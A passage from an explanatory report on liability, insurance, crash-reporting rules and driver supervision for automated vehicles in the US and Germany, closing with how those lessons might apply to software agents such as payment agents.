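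A maker could avoid these duties by never applying for authorization and selling its car as driver assistance. The act partly closes this loophole by making it an offense to market an unauthorized car in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself. A maker that wants to advertise its car as self-driving would then have to get it authorized and accept the duties that follow.

Germany has allowed drivers to look away from a Level 3 system since 2017, if they stay ready to take over. The vehicle's keeper, normally its owner, is strictly liable for injuries and must have insurance. The maximum strict liability doubles when an automated system is driving, to €10 million for deaths and injuries. Since 2021, Germany has also allowed Level 4 vehicles in approved areas, with a human "technical supervisor" who can switch them off remotely.

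A German victim therefore claims from the same insurer at Level 2 and Level 3 and doesn't have to prove whether the driver or the software was at fault. This protects victims well, but the maker has a reason to improve the car only if insurers pursue the maker for defects or buyers notice higher premiums. Mercedes-Benz and BMW have retreated from Level 3 in Germany too, which suggests that direct claims by victims were not the main obstacle.

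### Insurance and claims data

US states differ widely in how much cover they require for driverless cars. California requires companies to show that they can pay $5 million, through insurance, a bond or their own assets. Florida requires $1 million for driverless taxi networks, while Texas requires only the same cover as for an ordinary car. An ordinary driver in California needs $30,000 of cover for injuries to one person, and in 2019 Florida didn't require most drivers to insure against injuring others.

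None of these amounts comes close to the $129 million in losses in *Benavides*. A victim of a Waymo crash can claim from a company owned by Alphabet, but the driver of a poorly supervised Level 2 car may have almost nothing to pay a victim with. If the law holds only the driver responsible, the victim will bear much of the cost.

Insurance claims also provide some of the best evidence on driverless safety. Luigi Di Lillo and colleagues from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re examined 25.3 million driverless miles in *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (2024).

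| Liability claims over 25.3 million miles | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% |

Waymo helped write the study, and two injury claims is a small number to judge from. But chance alone is unlikely to explain the result, because a 95% confidence range for the true reduction in injury claims starts at about 72%. The study covers too few miles to compare deaths, since Americans drive about 80 million miles for each road death.

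The evidence for supervised systems is weaker. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and its sister organization, which collects insurers' claims, found little sign that partial automation in Nissan and BMW cars prevented crashes. Features that don't take over the driving, such as automatic emergency braking, did help.

An insurer may nevertheless reward automation rather than human control. In January 2026 the insurer Lemonade announced that it would charge about half as much per mile when Tesla's supervised system was driving. The discount is sensible if Lemonade's claims data support it. But drivers who watch the road pay the same as those who don't, unless Lemonade also bases its price on attention.

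### What crash reports disclose

Since 2021, NHTSA, the US road safety agency, has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated system was on within 30 seconds of impact. Under the terms that took effect in June 2025, they have five days to report a crash if someone dies or goes to the hospital, an airbag inflates, or the car hits a pedestrian or cyclist. They must also report less serious crashes of driverless systems each month if the damage exceeds $1,000. They no longer have to report a Level 2 crash merely because a car needed towing. These terms may have been amended since.

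The reports don't include how many miles each system drove, so they can't show which is safest. A maker whose cars send back detailed data will also learn of and report more crashes than one whose cars don't.

Companies can ask NHTSA to keep parts of a report confidential. According to an article quoted by DSHR's Blog (2026), Tesla keeps the descriptions of its driverless taxi crashes confidential as business information, while Waymo and Zoox publish theirs. Tesla's supervised cars have the same problem. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's data confirmed driver assistance was on in a crash that killed a man in New Jersey, but that the details were redacted.

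These details can decide a lawsuit. Electrek reports that Tesla told the victims in *Benavides* that certain crash data did not exist, and that the judge penalized the company in October 2025 after an independent researcher recovered the data. A useful reporting rule would therefore give victims access to the car's records even when the public can't see them.

### Checking whether the driver is watching

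A regulator can measure supervision more directly in a car than in an office, because a camera can record where the driver looks. The regulator could require makers to report how often drivers look away, how quickly they respond to a warning, and how many turn the system back on after a lockout. McGee's 23 strikeouts would have stood out in such a report long before the crash.

The driver needs time and the ability to act, as well as attention. In its investigation of red-light crashes, NHTSA is examining whether drivers had any warning or enough time to respond. A lawyer told Osmonbekov that people who rely on the system because they have slow reactions or poor eyesight are badly suited to back it up. Automation bias makes the driver's task even harder, as the fatal Uber test in Tempe showed.

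A regulator could use a simulator or a closed track to test whether ordinary owners catch the software's errors, since nobody should plant errors on a public road the way an auditor can in a payment system. The test would come after enough uneventful driving for the owners to relax. If most of them missed a red light that the software ignored, the maker shouldn't be able to rely on their supervision as a safeguard or a defense.

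### When full autonomy is safer

A driverless car run by a company that can pay for its crashes may be safer than a car whose owner is supposed to watch the road but doesn't. The company chooses the software and where the car may go, and it saves money when it prevents a crash. The maker of a Level 2 car controls its software, but much of the liability falls on the driver, who can't change that software.

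Having enough money doesn't make an operator careful or its technology good. Osmonbekov cites 14 crashes in 800,000 miles for Tesla's driverless taxi service in Austin, or one every 57,000 miles. That is about eight times the rate for American drivers, although the comparison is unfair because driverless services must report minor crashes that human drivers often don't report. A regulator should still require evidence of safety before it lets a company remove the driver.

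Waymo's taxis are also bounded in that they do one job and drive only in areas the company has approved. Their record supports limiting an AI system's task and environment, though it weakens the case for requiring constant human supervision.

Software agents differ from cars in several ways that matter for a rule:

- **Time to decide:** a driver may have two seconds to prevent a crash, but a payment can wait an hour for a clerk. Human authorization should therefore work better for many agents than it does for cars.
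- **Visible harm:** a crash leaves wreckage, injuries and usually a police report. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, note that purely virtual systems don't cause physical damage directly, and their victims may not notice the harm for weeks.
- **Comparable data:** insurers can compare claims per mile for human and automated drivers. No similar unit covers both paying a bill and deleting a database.
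- **Who can operate one:** a driverless taxi service needs a fleet, permits and a great deal of money, while anyone can download an open-weight model and connect it to a bank account.

The last difference makes it risky to copy the rules for driverless taxis without also copying the requirement that the operator can pay. A payment agent's equivalent of a taxi's service area would be a list of approved suppliers and a spending limit that the bank enforces. A firm that accepted those limits and had enough insurance to cover the agent's mistakes could reasonably let it make routine payments without a clerk.
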